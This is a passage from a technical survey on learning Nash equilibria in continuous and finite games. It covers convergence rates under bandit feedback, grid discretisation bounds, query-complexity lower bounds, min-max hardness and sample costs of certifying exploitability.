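For costs that are linear in the player's own action, Dong and colleagues need a different version of the algorithm and get $T^{-1/6}$, with the error measured by

$$\sum_i\langle\nabla_ic_i(x),\,x_i-x_i^*\rangle,$$

where $c_i$ is player $i$'s cost. In the game $xy$ this sum is $xy-xy=0$ at every profile, so a small value is no evidence of being near the equilibrium.

*Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (Maiti, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more meaningful measure, the $\varepsilon$ for which the current strategies form an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium. It covers zero-sum games in which the payoff is linear in each player's action and the action sets are convex and compact. With high probability, $\varepsilon$ is of order $T^{-1/4}$ after $T$ rounds, up to logarithms and powers of the dimensions.

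Their algorithm works in phases, and phase $t$ lasts about $t^3$ rounds. In half of the rounds, a player uses its current average strategy. In the other half, it mixes in a trial action with weight $1/t^2$. The difference in payoff between the two kinds of round, divided by $1/t^2$, gives the payoff of the trial action plus noise. The opponent's experiments disturb the comparison, but they have the same weight, so the noise stays bounded after the division. Two-query estimates fail under bandit feedback when the opponent moves as much as the player does, and this method avoids that problem. The average strategy after $t$ phases has an error of order $1/t$, and $t$ phases take about $t^4$ rounds, which gives the exponent 1/4.

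In finite zero-sum games with bandit feedback, the current strategies also converge more slowly than the average ones. According to *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* (2026), the best possible rate is $t^{-1/3}$ in expectation for the current strategies and $t^{-1/2}$ for the average ones. Maiti and colleagues caution that their feedback differs, because their players observe the payoff of a whole mixture, not of one sampled action.

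### Shared constraints

Players sometimes face a joint limit, such as a cap on total emissions or on the capacity of a network. *Convergence Rate of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Learning in Strongly Monotone Games* handles linear joint limits by adding an artificial player that sets a price for using the shared resource. The price rises when the players exceed the limit and falls when they stay below it. If total output in the Cournot game were capped at 4, the solution would be $(2,2)$ with a price of 3 per unit, which cancels each firm's slope of 3.

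The price player's payoff is linear in the price, so the enlarged game is not strongly monotone even if the original is. The algorithm adds a small penalty on the price and gradually shrinks it, which slows convergence. The mean squared distance falls almost as fast as $n^{-1/4}$ with one payoff per round and $n^{-1/2}$ with a second payoff at the pivots. If the solution lies in the interior of the players' own action sets, the rates improve slightly, to about $n^{-4/15}$ and $n^{-4/7}$.

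The next table converts these rates into rounds in the same way as before. The error measures differ, so only counts that use the same measure can be compared.

| Game | Source | What the error measures | Rate | Rounds for 0.01, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone, curved costs, one payoff | Dong and colleagues | divergence built from $p$ | $n^{-1/4}$ | $10^8$ |
| Monotone, linear costs, one payoff | Dong and colleagues | sum of gradient terms | $n^{-1/6}$ | $10^{12}$ |
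| Zero-sum, linear in each action, one payoff | Maiti and colleagues | largest gain from deviating | $n^{-1/4}$ | $10^8$ |
| Strongly monotone with a shared limit, one payoff | *Convergence Rate of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Learning in Strongly Monotone Games* | mean squared distance | $n^{-1/4}$ | $10^8$ |
| Strongly monotone with a shared limit, two payoffs | the same | mean squared distance | $n^{-1/2}$ | $10^4$ |

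None of these rates has a matching lower bound for its own setting. For games with shared constraints and noisy payoffs, the strongest lower bound that carries over is Shamir's $n^{-1/2}$, and it is an open problem whether an algorithm that observes a single payoff per round can attain it.

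## Discretising the actions, and the limits of any sampling method

The convergence rates above all rely on monotonicity or a condition close to it. An older approach avoids such conditions by restricting each player to a finite set of evenly spaced actions and solving the resulting finite game. Its error guarantee also covers games like the pursuit game, where gradient ascent fails. Its drawback is that each additional coordinate of the action multiplies the number of grid points.

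### The error of a grid

Suppose that a player who moves its own action by a distance $r$ changes its payoff by at most $Lr$, whatever the others do. Choose a grid with spacing $h$, so that every action lies within $h/2$ of a grid point, and let $s$ be an equilibrium, possibly mixed, of the game played on the grid. Now let player $i$ deviate to its best action $a$ in the whole continuum, and let $a'$ be the grid point nearest to $a$. Then

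$$u_i(a,s_{-i})\;\le\;u_i(a',s_{-i})+\frac{Lh}{2}\;\le\;u_i(s)+\frac{Lh}{2}.$$

The first inequality holds because averaging over the others' random actions cannot make the payoff steeper. The second holds because $a'$ is on the grid, where player $i$ has no profitable deviation from $s$. So $s$ is an $(Lh/2)$-equilibrium of the original game. If the solver finds only an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium of the grid game, the errors add up to $\varepsilon+Lh/2$. The argument works for any number of players.

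For $L=1$ and an error of 0.05, the grid spacing has to be 0.1. On the unit interval, the ten points 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95 are enough. With $d$ coordinates the grid has $10^d$ points, which is 1,000 actions per player in three dimensions and a million in six. These counts measure distance by the largest difference in any coordinate. If $L$ refers to Euclidean distance, the nearest grid point can be $\sqrt d$ times farther away, and keeping the error at 0.05 raises the counts to 5,832 and 244 million.

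Constraints reduce the number of actions, but not by enough to keep the payoff table small. In Colonel Blotto, a player who splits its budget into 20 units can allocate them in 231 ways across three battlefields, 53,130 ways across six, and 10,015,005 ways across ten. At four bytes per payoff, the table for two players takes about 11 gigabytes with six battlefields and 400 terabytes with ten.

The true error is often far below $Lh/2$. If firms in the Cournot game may produce only whole numbers, $L$ is 18 and the bound is 9, which equals a firm's equilibrium profit, but at any grid equilibrium a firm can gain at most 0.25 by deviating. A smooth payoff is nearly flat around its peak, so rounding to the grid loses each player at most $Mh^2/8$ in one dimension, where $M$ bounds the size of the second derivative. With $M=1$ and best responses inside the action set, two points per unit interval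 are enough for an error of 0.05 in one dimension, and 4,096 points are enough in six dimensions.

The whole-number Cournot game also has more equilibria than the original. Besides $(3,3)$, the profiles $(2,4)$ and $(4,2)$ are equilibria on the grid, because a firm is indifferent between 2 and 3 when the other produces 4, and between 3 and 4 when the other produces 2. These two profiles are 0.25-equilibria of the original game, as the bound guarantees, but each firm's quantity is one unit away from the original equilibrium.

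When the best response lies at the edge of the action set, the error shrinks only in proportion to $h$. In the pursuit game with the ten actions $\pm0.1,\pm0.3,\dots,\pm0.9$, the equilibrium has player 1 choosing $-0.9$ or $0.9$ with equal probability, and player 2 choosing $-0.1$ or $0.1$ with equal probability. In the full game, player 1 could gain 0.19 by moving to $-1$ or $1$, while player 2 could gain only 0.01 by moving to 0. A grid of eleven points from $-1$ to $1$ has exactly the same equilibrium as the full game because it contains $-1$, 0 and 1.

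### Payoffs that jump

When a payoff jumps, no finite $L$ exists and the proof fails, but the grid may still work. For example, the first-price auction with two bidders and uniform values can be restricted to bids of 0.04, 0.08 and so on, with an even chance of winning a tie. In one equilibrium of this restricted game, each bidder halves their value and rounds to the nearest multiple of 0.04, staying out if the result is zero.

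The rival's bids are now all on grid points, so a bid slightly above one of them wins every tie there. A bidder with value 1 gains 0.021 by doing this, and the average gain over all values is about 0.01, or 6% of a bidder's profit. The gain is small because only 8% of rivals share any one bid, and halving the grid spacing halves the gain. If the rival's value were known and the rival always made the same bid, bidding slightly more would win every tie, and the gain could be many times larger.

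### Payoff queries in a finite zero-sum game

How many simulator runs does the finite game take? With two players, $k$ actions each and exact payoffs, $k^2$ runs fill in the whole table, and a linear program then solves the game without further queries. Noise makes this much more expensive. Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff (2023), in *Instance-dependent Sample Complexity Bounds for Zero-sum Matrix Games*, show that it is enough to sample every entry

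$$\frac{8\log(2k^2/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

times and solve the game of averages, which gives an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium with probability at least $1-\delta$.

A learning algorithm avoids filling in the table. In each round the solver draws one action from each player's current mixed strategy and runs each player's $k$ actions against the other's draw, which takes $2k$ runs. It then multiplies each action's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's payoff, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. *Towards Characterizing the First-order Query Complexity of Learning (Approximate) Nash Equilibria* (Hadiji, Sachs and colleagues, 2023) recounts that the average strategies of such learners form an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium after about $\log k/\varepsilon^2$ rounds if each player sees its expected payoffs. Sampling the other player's action does not change the order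 of the number of rounds, so the total is about $k\log k/\varepsilon^2$ noisy payoffs.

The table applies these formulas to an error of 0.05. The middle column uses payoff noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a 95% chance of success. The last column ignores constants.

| Actions per player | Every entry once, exact payoffs | Every entry repeatedly, noisy payoffs | Learning from sampled actions |
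|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 2.7 million | 9,200 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 56 billion | 2.8 million |
| 1,000,000 | $10^{12}$ | $10^{17}$ | 5.5 billion |

When payoffs are noisy, learning needs far fewer samples than filling in the full payoff table. With exact payoffs, it needs fewer only above roughly 3,200 actions. Hadiji and colleagues cite a proof that any algorithm reading single entries needs on the order of $k\log k$ of them once $\varepsilon$ is below about $1/\log k$, so no such algorithm can improve much on that factor.

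In a continuous game, both the grid and the learning contribute to the solver's error. If a total error of 0.05 is split equally between them and $L=1$, the grid needs 20 points per dimension. The formula then gives 96,000 payoffs for actions with one coordinate, 115 million for three and about $1.8\times10^{12}$ for six. In a strongly monotone game, the number of payoffs grows only as a power of the dimension.

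The number of samples grows exponentially with dimension because each round tries every grid point. The number of rounds grows only with $\log k$. With ten grid points per dimension, $\log k$ rises by 2.3 for each dimension, so six dimensions take six times as many rounds as one.

*Minimizing Regret on Reflexive Banach Spaces and Learning Nash Equilibria* (Balandat, Krichene and colleagues, 2016) develops a theory that doesn't need a grid. Each player keeps a probability density over a continuous action set and updates it by dual averaging. The payoffs only have to be uniformly continuous, and the action sets need not be convex. In zero-sum games, the distribution of past actions converges to the set of equilibria with probability 1. But each update uses the payoff of every action, and a simulator returns payoffs one action at a time.

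In some games, estimating the value takes fewer samples than in the worst case. Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff study a game in which player 1 earns 1 if both players choose the same of two actions and 0 otherwise. If the solver samples each entry $T$ times, each player's mixture is off by about $1/\sqrt T$. The payoff at the resulting profile depends on the product of the two errors, so it is within about $1/T$ of the game's value. Estimating the value to within 0.01 therefore takes on the order of 100 samples per entry instead of 10,000. A player's gain from deviating depends only on the other player's error and falls as $1/\sqrt T$, so the saving does not extend to exploitability.

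### What exact gradients would save

In a finite game, the gradient of a player's payoff with respect to its own action probabilities is the list of its actions' expected payoffs. If each query returns this list exactly, the optimistic learning described earlier needs about $\log k/\varepsilon$ queries. This was the best rate for two decades, until *Solving Zero-Sum Games with Fewer Matrix-Vector Products* (Karmarkar, O'Carroll and Sidford, 2026) improved it to $\varepsilon^{-8/9}$, up to logarithms. Ignoring logarithms, this reduces the number of queries for an error of 0.01 from about 100 to about 60. The best known lower bound is $\varepsilon^{-2/5}$, or about 6 queries, and it applies only to deterministic algorithms.

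None of this carries over to a simulator. When the rival mixes over all its actions, computing one exact list for each player uses every entry of the table, so a single query of this type requires $k^2$ payoffs.

Exact answers can also carry an unrealistic amount of information, which is one reason lower bounds are hard to prove here. Hadiji and colleagues show that if every payoff is known to be 0 or 1, one query reveals the whole table. If player 2 plays its actions with probabilities in the ratio 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the binary digits of each expected payoff give a row of the table.

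### Many players

The number of action profiles grows exponentially with the number of players, and in general a solver has to query a large share of them. Goldberg and Katzman (2021), in *Lower Bounds for the Query Complexity of Equilibria in Lipschitz Games*, trace the history of this result. Sergiu Hart and Yishay Mansour proved an exponential bound for exact equilibria. Yakov Babichenko, in *Query Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2013), extended it to randomised algorithms and a fixed positive error, for equilibria in which every action a player uses is nearly optimal. Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, proved that finding an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium of an $n$-player game takes $2^{\Omega(n)}$ queries for some constant $\varepsilon$, where $\Omega(n)$ means at least a constant multiple of $n$. This bound holds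 even if a constant fraction of the players may be far from a best response.

With two players, the solver can read both payoff tables, so the number of queries is only polynomial in the number of actions (Babichenko and Rubinstein, 2016, *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria*). When the game is not zero-sum, the bottleneck is instead the computation that follows. Under a standard complexity assumption, Rubinstein's theorem implies that finding an approximate equilibrium of a $k\times k$ game takes about $k^{\log k}$ time for some constant error.

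These worst cases are games whose payoffs follow no pattern. According to *Computational Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium in Large Games* (2014), a polynomial number of queries is enough if a short description determines all the payoffs, as a demand curve does in a Cournot market, although the computation can still be hard.

Goldberg and Katzman study games in which no player can change another's payoff by more than $\lambda$. For small $\lambda$ such a game always has a pure $\varepsilon$-equilibrium, but finding one takes a number of queries exponential in $n\lambda/\varepsilon$. If payoffs also depend only on how many players choose each action, about $n\log n$ payoffs suffice for an error of $3\lambda$.

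### When the players cannot see each other's actions

Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025), in *The Harder Path*, use a game of two actions each to explain why current strategies lag behind average ones under bandit feedback. Player 1 wants to keep its loss low. Its average losses are

| | Rival plays 1 | Rival plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays 1 | $2/3-\eta$ | $1/3+\eta$ |
| Player 1 plays 2 | $1/3$ | $2/3$ |

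where $\eta$ is a small number whose sign player 1 does not know. If $\eta=0.01$, player 1 should play its first action with probability 0.515, and if $\eta=-0.01$, with probability 0.485. The rival's best strategy is an even mixture in both cases. Against an even mixture both of player 1's actions lose exactly 1/2 on average, so player 1 learns nothing about $\eta$ from an opponent who plays well.

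If the rival plays its first action with probability $\tfrac12+\delta$, the average loss of player 1's first action differs by $4\delta\eta$ between the two possible games, so player 1 needs on the order of $1/(\delta\eta)^2$ rounds to tell them apart. If the rival is free to play badly, it can keep $\delta$ at 1/2, and about $1/\eta^2$ rounds are enough. If the rival's current strategy also has to be good, $\delta$ must shrink to about $\eta$, and player 1 needs about $1/\eta^4$ rounds. For $\eta=0.01$, that is $10^8$ rounds instead of $10^4$.

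This gives the limit of $T^{-1/4}$ on the root mean square of exploitability. The limit on expected exploitability is the $T^{-1/3}$ given earlier, and a simple scheme reaches it. In round $t$, the players explore by running an ordinary bandit algorithm with probability $t^{-1/3}$, and otherwise play the average strategy that the algorithm has produced so far. Exploring adds about $t^{-1/3}$ to the expected exploitability. By round $t$, the algorithm has had about $t^{2/3}$ rounds of data, so its own error is about $(t^{2/3})^{-1/2} = t^{-1/3}$.

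The barrier disappears if the players see each other's actions, because each can then estimate the individual entries of the payoff table. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* (Hait, Li et al., 2026) uses this to reach a rate of $t^{-1/2}$ with high probability. Its method re-solves an estimated game after 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, with a penalty that keeps every action's probability above zero. The penalty matters because a solver can judge a pair of actions only by the payoffs of deviations from it, including deviations to bad actions that it would otherwise stop sampling.

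*Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Abe, Ariu and Wang, 2026) analyses an even simpler rule, in which one learner controls both players. Each round, the learner draws a random payoff table that fits the data so far and plays that table's equilibrium. If the game has a unique equilibrium, exploitability summed over $T$ rounds grows as $\sqrt T$. If that equilibrium is pure, the sum grows only as $\log T$, because small errors in the table change the probabilities in a mixed equilibrium but do not change a pure one.

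The slower rates apply to firms learning in a live market but do not matter for a solver with a simulator. The solver observes every action, and a bad experiment uses one query but loses no money. On a grid, it can also return the average strategy, since each strategy is a list of probabilities.

*Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) proves a convergence rate of $t^{-1/4}$ in games that move between several states, where the players do not see each other's actions. The error bound is proportional to the total number of actions, so if the number of grid points doubles, guaranteeing the same accuracy takes 16 times as many rounds.

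### Sequential games

The grid proof above depends on nobody reacting to the action. In a sequential game, such as poker with free bet sizes, later players see the action and respond. An equilibrium computed on a grid doesn't include responses to bets off the grid, so players usually respond to such a bet as if it were the nearest one on the grid. An error bound then has to include the effect of everyone continuing the game as if the grid bet had been made, and this effect accumulates over the moves.

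Until 2015 people chose such grids by rule of thumb. *Simultaneous incremental support adjustment and metagame solving* (2024) credits Christian Kroer and Tuomas Sandholm with the first framework that bounds the loss. The framework builds on their earlier bounds for abstractions, which are smaller games that stand in for a large one. According to *Imperfect-Recall Abstractions with Bounds in Games* (2014), a solver can also merge situations that a player would otherwise distinguish, and the bounds for removing actions and for merging situations add up.

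The size of the game remains a problem. With ten bet sizes and four decisions for each of two players, the betting can go $10^8$ ways. Later methods therefore choose the finite set of actions as they run instead of fixing it in advance.

### Auctions on a grid

In auctions a grid has to cover the values as well as the bids. *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022) does this with simultaneous online dual averaging, or SODA. In its example, a first-price auction with two bidders, 20 possible values and 20 possible bids, a strategy is a $20\times20$ matrix whose entry $s_{kl}$ is the probability that the bidder has value $v_k$ and bids $b_l$. Each row must sum to the probability of its value, which can be split among the bids in any way, so mixed strategies need no special treatment.

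A bidder's expected payoff is linear in its own matrix. The coefficient of $s_{kl}$ is

$$(v_k-b_l)\,W_l,$$

where $W_l$ is the probability that a bid of $b_l$ wins against the rival's current matrix. All 400 coefficients follow from the rival's column sums, with no random sampling. Dual averaging adds the coefficients up over the rounds and moves probability in each row towards the bids with the highest totals.

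An equilibrium of this finite game is an equilibrium of the discretised auction, and how close it is to one of the real auction depends on the spacing. As a rough guide to the error, the rounded strategy with bids 0.04 apart has a root mean square error of 0.012 and a maximum error of 0.02. In the same auction with values from 0 to 10, neural pseudogradient ascent had a typical error of 0.007, or 0.0007 when values are rescaled to between 0 and 1. On that scale, its largest gain from deviating was 0.0006, against 0.021 for the grid. The grid would need roughly 400 bids to match the neural method's accuracy. That is still a small problem, while the neural method simulated about 17 million auctions per bidder in every step, so the grid is the better choice with one item.

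The comparison reverses with more items or more bidders. If each bidder values and bids on two items separately, using 20 levels for each value and bid gives a matrix with 160,000 entries, and three items give 64 million. SODA also assumes the payoffs are known. If they come only from a simulator, the solver first has to tabulate them for each combination of own value, own bid and rivals' bids. With one item and 20 levels, this takes 8,000 runs for two bidders, 64 million for five and $2\times10^{14}$ for ten, unless the solver uses the fact that only the highest rival bid matters.

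A grid also treats neighbouring actions as unrelated, so a solver cannot apply what it learns about a bid of 0.40 to a bid of 0.44, as it could with a neural network or a learned mixture. This helps when the payoff has several peaks, because an algorithm that tries every grid point cannot get stuck on the wrong peak, as gradient ascent does in the pursuit game.

### Hidden peaks

No method can avoid the exponential cost in general, even for games with one player. An $\varepsilon$-equilibrium of a one-player game is an action whose payoff is within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum, so finding one is global optimisation.

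Suppose the unit cube in $d$ dimensions is divided into $9^d$ cells with sides of length 1/9. The payoff is 0 everywhere except in one cell, where it rises with slope 1 to a peak of $1/18\approx0.056$ at the centre. A solver that must come within 0.05 of the maximum has to find that cell, and every query elsewhere returns 0 and rules out only the cell it falls in. There are 729 cells in three dimensions and 531,441 in six, and even a solver that searches in random order has to try half of them for an even chance of finding the right one. The grid of the first proof has 1,000 and 1,000,000 points in these dimensions, so it is close to the best that any method can do when only $L$ is known about the payoffs.

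Gradients do not help, because the slope is also 0 outside the cell. Smoothing the payoff does not help either, because a perturbation wide enough to reach the peak from anywhere hits it only once in about $9^d$ draws. Such peaks cannot occur when the payoff is concave in the player's own action, which is why gradient methods can avoid needing exponentially many samples in monotone games.

### Zero-sum games without concavity

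Since the global problem is out of reach, a solver might settle for a local solution, a pair of actions from which neither player can gain much by a small move. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, note that this makes the problem easy for one player, because gradient descent finds an approximate local minimum in a number of queries proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, whatever the dimension. They prove that it does not make the problem easy for two players with opposed interests.

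They define a local min-max point by two numbers: neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by moving a distance of at most $\delta$. What happens depends on how $\delta$ compares with $\varepsilon$, with the largest slope $G$ of the payoff, and with the rate $L'$ at which the slope can change:

- If $\delta<\varepsilon/G$, every point qualifies.
- If $\delta<\sqrt{2\varepsilon/L'}$, a solution always exists. Finding one is as hard as any problem in the class PPAD, which contains the search for Nash equilibria in finite games and for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm.
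- If $\delta$ is about as large as the whole action set, a solution may not exist, as in the pursuit game. Deciding whether one exists is NP-hard even for a constant $\varepsilon$.

In the middle case, Daskalakis and colleagues also proved that any algorithm that receives payoffs and gradients needs a number of queries exponential in the dimension $d$, even if $G$, $L'$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$ grow only polynomially with $d$. This bound does not rest on any unproved conjecture about computation.

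Finding an equilibrium differs from minimisation because of the paths that improving moves follow. If both players minimise the same function, as in a potential game, every improving move lowers it, so a path cannot return to its start and its length is limited by how far the function can fall. With opposed players, one move raises the payoff and the next lowers it again. A path can then be extremely long or form a cycle while the payoff repeats the same few values, so the payoff at a point does not show how far along the path the point lies.

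The proof uses constraints under which the actions available to one player depend on the other's action. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) proves PPAD-hardness even for payoffs that are linear in each player's action, like $xy$, if the two players face different constraints. The shared constraints treated earlier are easier because the same Lagrange multiplier enforces them for every player and the game is strongly monotone.

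In most games each player chooses from its own set, and for these the question stayed open until 2026. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) settled it for the simplest case, in which each player chooses a point in its own cube $[0,1]^d$. The paper considers approximate stationary points, where neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$, to first order, by moving within its cube. This is a weak requirement, which both players standing at 0 in the pursuit game would meet. Finding such a point still takes a number of queries exponential in a power of $d$, even for algorithms that see derivatives up to any fixed order and for algorithms with unlimited computing time between queries.

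| Result | Game | What the solver must find | Error | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden peak | one player, slope at most 1 | a nearly best action | 0.05 | about $9^d$ |
| Rubinstein | $n$ players, finitely many actions | a mixed $\varepsilon$-equilibrium | a constant | $2^{\Omega(n)}$ |
| Daskalakis and colleagues | two players, zero-sum, joint constraints | a local min-max point | shrinking as a power of $1/d$ | exponential in a power of $d$ |
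| Bernasconi and colleagues | two players, zero-sum, separate cubes | a stationary point | shrinking as a power of $1/d$ | exponential in a power of $d$ |

Gradients would not lower the counts in the first, third and fourth rows. Rubinstein's bound is for queries that return payoffs.

The two min-max theorems rule out a general algorithm with a polynomial guarantee, but they imply little about games of ordinary size. The construction of Bernasconi and colleagues embeds a puzzle with $m$ parts, which takes on the order of $2^{m^{1/3}}$ queries to solve, in a game where each player has about $m^{12}$ coordinates. With $d$ coordinates per player, the exponent grows roughly as $d^{1/36}$, which is only about 1.5 when $d$ is a million. The construction also requires an error of order $1/d$ or smaller.

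The min-max question remains open for a fixed error such as 0.05. These theorems do not rule out an algorithm that finds a stationary point in about $d^{1/\varepsilon}$ queries, although at $\varepsilon=0.05$ that would be $d^{20}$ queries.

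## Measuring distance from equilibrium with samples

Outside monotone games, few theorems guarantee that a solver has reached an equilibrium, so its output needs checking. Exploitability is the natural check, but it is hard to compute from black-box payoffs because it requires every player's best response. Finding a best response means finding the global maximum of a payoff function over a continuum of actions from noisy samples. Checking only small moves can miss large gains. At $(1,1)$ in the pursuit game, both players' slopes are zero and a small move gains player 1 almost nothing, yet exploitability is at its maximum of 4.

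The check is easier than solving the game because the other players stay fixed, so nothing can cycle, and because the search can ignore mixed strategies.

### Ways to search for the best deviation

The simplest estimator tests a grid of actions. Martin and Sandholm drew 100 observations for a player and, for each one, 300 states of the information hidden from that player. They tested 100 actions per observation, or 231 in Colonel Blotto. Testing 100 actions in every state takes 3 million runs per player.

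Other researchers train a best response. In *Joint-Perturbation Simultaneous Pseudo-Gradient*, the same two researchers trained one for each player with evolution strategies, for 1,024 iterations with batches of 256, and then averaged payoffs over 1,024 plays. In *Regularized Policy Gradient with Learned Mixtures of Gaussians for Games*, Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how much each update can change the strategy. In their sequential games, training a strategy took less than 4 hours, while estimating its exploitability took up to 12.

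*DiffNash* uses an evolutionary search to look for the best response in its forest security game, where guards patrol against illegal loggers. The search starts with 50 candidate actions. In each of 20 rounds, it keeps the best 10 and adds four randomly perturbed copies of each. It tests each candidate against 100 opponent actions, then evaluates the best one against 1,000.

| Estimator | Runs per player for the search | Runs to measure the chosen deviation |
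|---|---|---|
| Grid of actions | 3 million | none described |
| Evolution strategies | at least 262,144 | 1,024 |
| Evolutionary search | about 100,000 | 1,000 |

### Searches that stop short

A search that misses the best deviation underestimates exploitability. Suppose that in the pursuit game player 1 plays 1 and player 2 plays 0.2. Player 2 could save 0.64 by moving to 1. Player 1 earns 0.64 and could gain another 0.80 by moving to $-1$, but a local search starting from 1 stays there because every nearby action is worse. The estimated exploitability is then 0.64 instead of 1.44.

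The estimate can be negative, although exploitability cannot. An estimator subtracts the current strategy's payoff from the trained response's payoff, and a badly trained response may earn less than the current strategy. Kubíček and colleagues got negative values in a sequential version of Colonel Blotto and explained that a PPO-trained response gives only a lower bound. Including the current strategy among the candidate responses would raise these values to zero, but it would not find any better deviation that training missed.

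In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) measured how much of the true value a trained response misses. Their method combines a neural network with a tree search that can consult the opponent's strategy. In two small games, Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, it found between 86% and 99.6% of that value. They also tested it on three simple strategies in a large poker game, alongside local best response, an older poker-specific search that assumes both players will only check or call for the rest of the hand. The values are in big blinds per game.

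| Strategy under test | True value | Trained response | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always call | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

Each method misses about a third of the value for one strategy and almost nothing for the others, so no fixed correction can remove the error.

Failing to find a deviation is weak evidence that none exists. In chess, the trained response learned to beat a program trained for 50,000 batches, but not versions of it trained for 100,000 or more. Timbers and colleagues suspect that it never won a game against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from. In Go, the trained response did beat a much stronger program, by exploiting how that program handled scoring at the end of the game.

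Testing a strategy against a strong opponent is easier than computing a best response to the strategy, but it is a poor substitute. In Leduc poker, a nearly perfect equilibrium strategy won only 30% of what a best response could have won from a weak opponent, because an equilibrium strategy is designed to limit its own losses, not to exploit the opponent's mistakes.

### Maxima of noisy averages

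Noise causes the opposite error, making exploitability look larger than it is. Suppose that at an exact equilibrium a player has 100 actions with the same expected payoff as its current strategy, as the actions in a mixed strategy do. If payoffs have a standard deviation of 0.5, the largest possible for payoffs between 0 and 1, and the estimator averages 300 independent runs for each action, each average has a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{300}\approx0.029$. The highest of the 100 averages is typically about 2.5 standard errors above the true payoff, so the player appears able to gain about 0.07. With two such players, the estimated exploitability is about 0.14 instead of zero.

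Halving the estimator's upward bias takes four times as many runs. Averaging over observations doesn't reduce the bias, because the estimator picks the best action separately for each observation, so every term in the average is too high. More observations only narrow the confidence interval around the biased value. Testing all actions against the same opponent draws does reduce the bias, since much of the noise then affects all actions equally.

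The estimator removes the bias by choosing a deviation with one batch of runs and measuring its payoff with a fresh batch. Because the second batch had no influence on the choice, its average is an unbiased estimate of the chosen deviation's payoff. On average, the gain estimated from the second batch is at most the true gain from the best tested action, and the largest gain estimated from the first batch is at least that. Reporting both estimates therefore gives lower and upper bounds, on average, on the gain from the best tested action.

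The estimates still contain random error. With a payoff standard deviation of 0.5 and 1,024 fresh runs each for the deviation and the current strategy, one player's estimated gain has a standard error of 0.022. The sum over ten players has a standard error of about 0.07. At an exact equilibrium, the estimated sum would be negative about half the time, even if every search had succeeded.

### What a certificate costs

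A certificate is a statement that, with high probability, no tested deviation gains more than a given amount. Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of runs. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the average of $N$ independent runs is more than $\varepsilon$ from its expected value with probability at most $2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$. For all of $K$ deviations to be accurate at once with probability $1-\alpha$, it is enough that

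$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2K/\alpha)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

With 100 deviations, an error of at most 0.01 and 95% confidence, this takes about 41,500 runs per deviation, or 4.1 million per player. The payoff of the current strategy also has an error of up to 0.01, so the estimated gain can be off by up to 0.02. With 300 runs per deviation, the same formula guarantees only that the error for each deviation is at most 0.12.

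*Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026) bounds exploitability in finite games with simulated payoffs in a similar way. The proof starts from the event that all sampled payoff entries are accurate at once, then adds the sampling error to the solver's error.

Proving that a profile is exploitable takes far fewer samples, because one profitable deviation is enough. Measuring the payoff of a single deviation to within 0.01 takes about 18,400 runs that the search did not use, however many actions the search rejected.

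A certificate also needs fewer runs for deviations that are clearly bad. If an action earns 0.2 less than the current strategy, an error of 0.1 is enough to rule it out, which takes about 415 runs. This does not help with the actions played at a mixed equilibrium, because they all earn the same.

In an auction, a certificate for 100 values and 100 bids covers 10,000 value-bid pairs. If the auction is a black box, this takes about 64,500 runs per pair, or 645 million in total. Someone who knows the rules can instead draw 64,500 sets of rival bids once and use them to calculate the payoff of every pair.

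### Actions between the tested ones

These estimates cover only the tested actions, and the hidden peak of the previous section could be at an untested one. Ruling that out requires a limit on how fast payoffs change. With slope limit $L$ and grid spacing $h$, adding $Lh/2$ to the certified gain covers all actions. For $L=1$ and 100 evenly spaced actions on the unit interval, this adds 0.005. For the million-point grid in six dimensions, it adds 0.05, and certifying that grid to within 0.01 would take about $9\times10^{10}$ runs.

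When payoffs jump, even a fine grid can miss a profitable deviation. In the auction with bids in steps of 0.04, testing the computed strategy on the same grid finds no gain from deviating, although a bidder could gain by bidding just above a grid point.

Pieroth and Sandholm (2024), in *Verifying Approximate Equilibrium in Auctions*, give a condition that rules this out. They call a set of sampled payoff functions $(w,v)$-dispersed if, in any window reaching $w$ to either side of a bid, at most $v$ of the $N$ functions jump. Moving a bid by at most $w$ then changes the average payoff by at most

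$$\frac{N-v}{N}\,Lw+\frac{2v}{N}$$

when payoffs lie between $-1$ and 1. The first term covers the functions without a jump and the second those with one.

In the earlier first-price auction, where the rival's bid is uniform between 0 and 0.5, each sampled payoff jumps at the rival's bid. With 10,000 samples, a window with $w=0.01$ contains about 400 jumps, and the formula gives an error of up to 0.09. With $w=0.001$, the window contains about 40 jumps, and the error limit falls to 0.009. A grid of 500 bids is fine enough for this smaller window.

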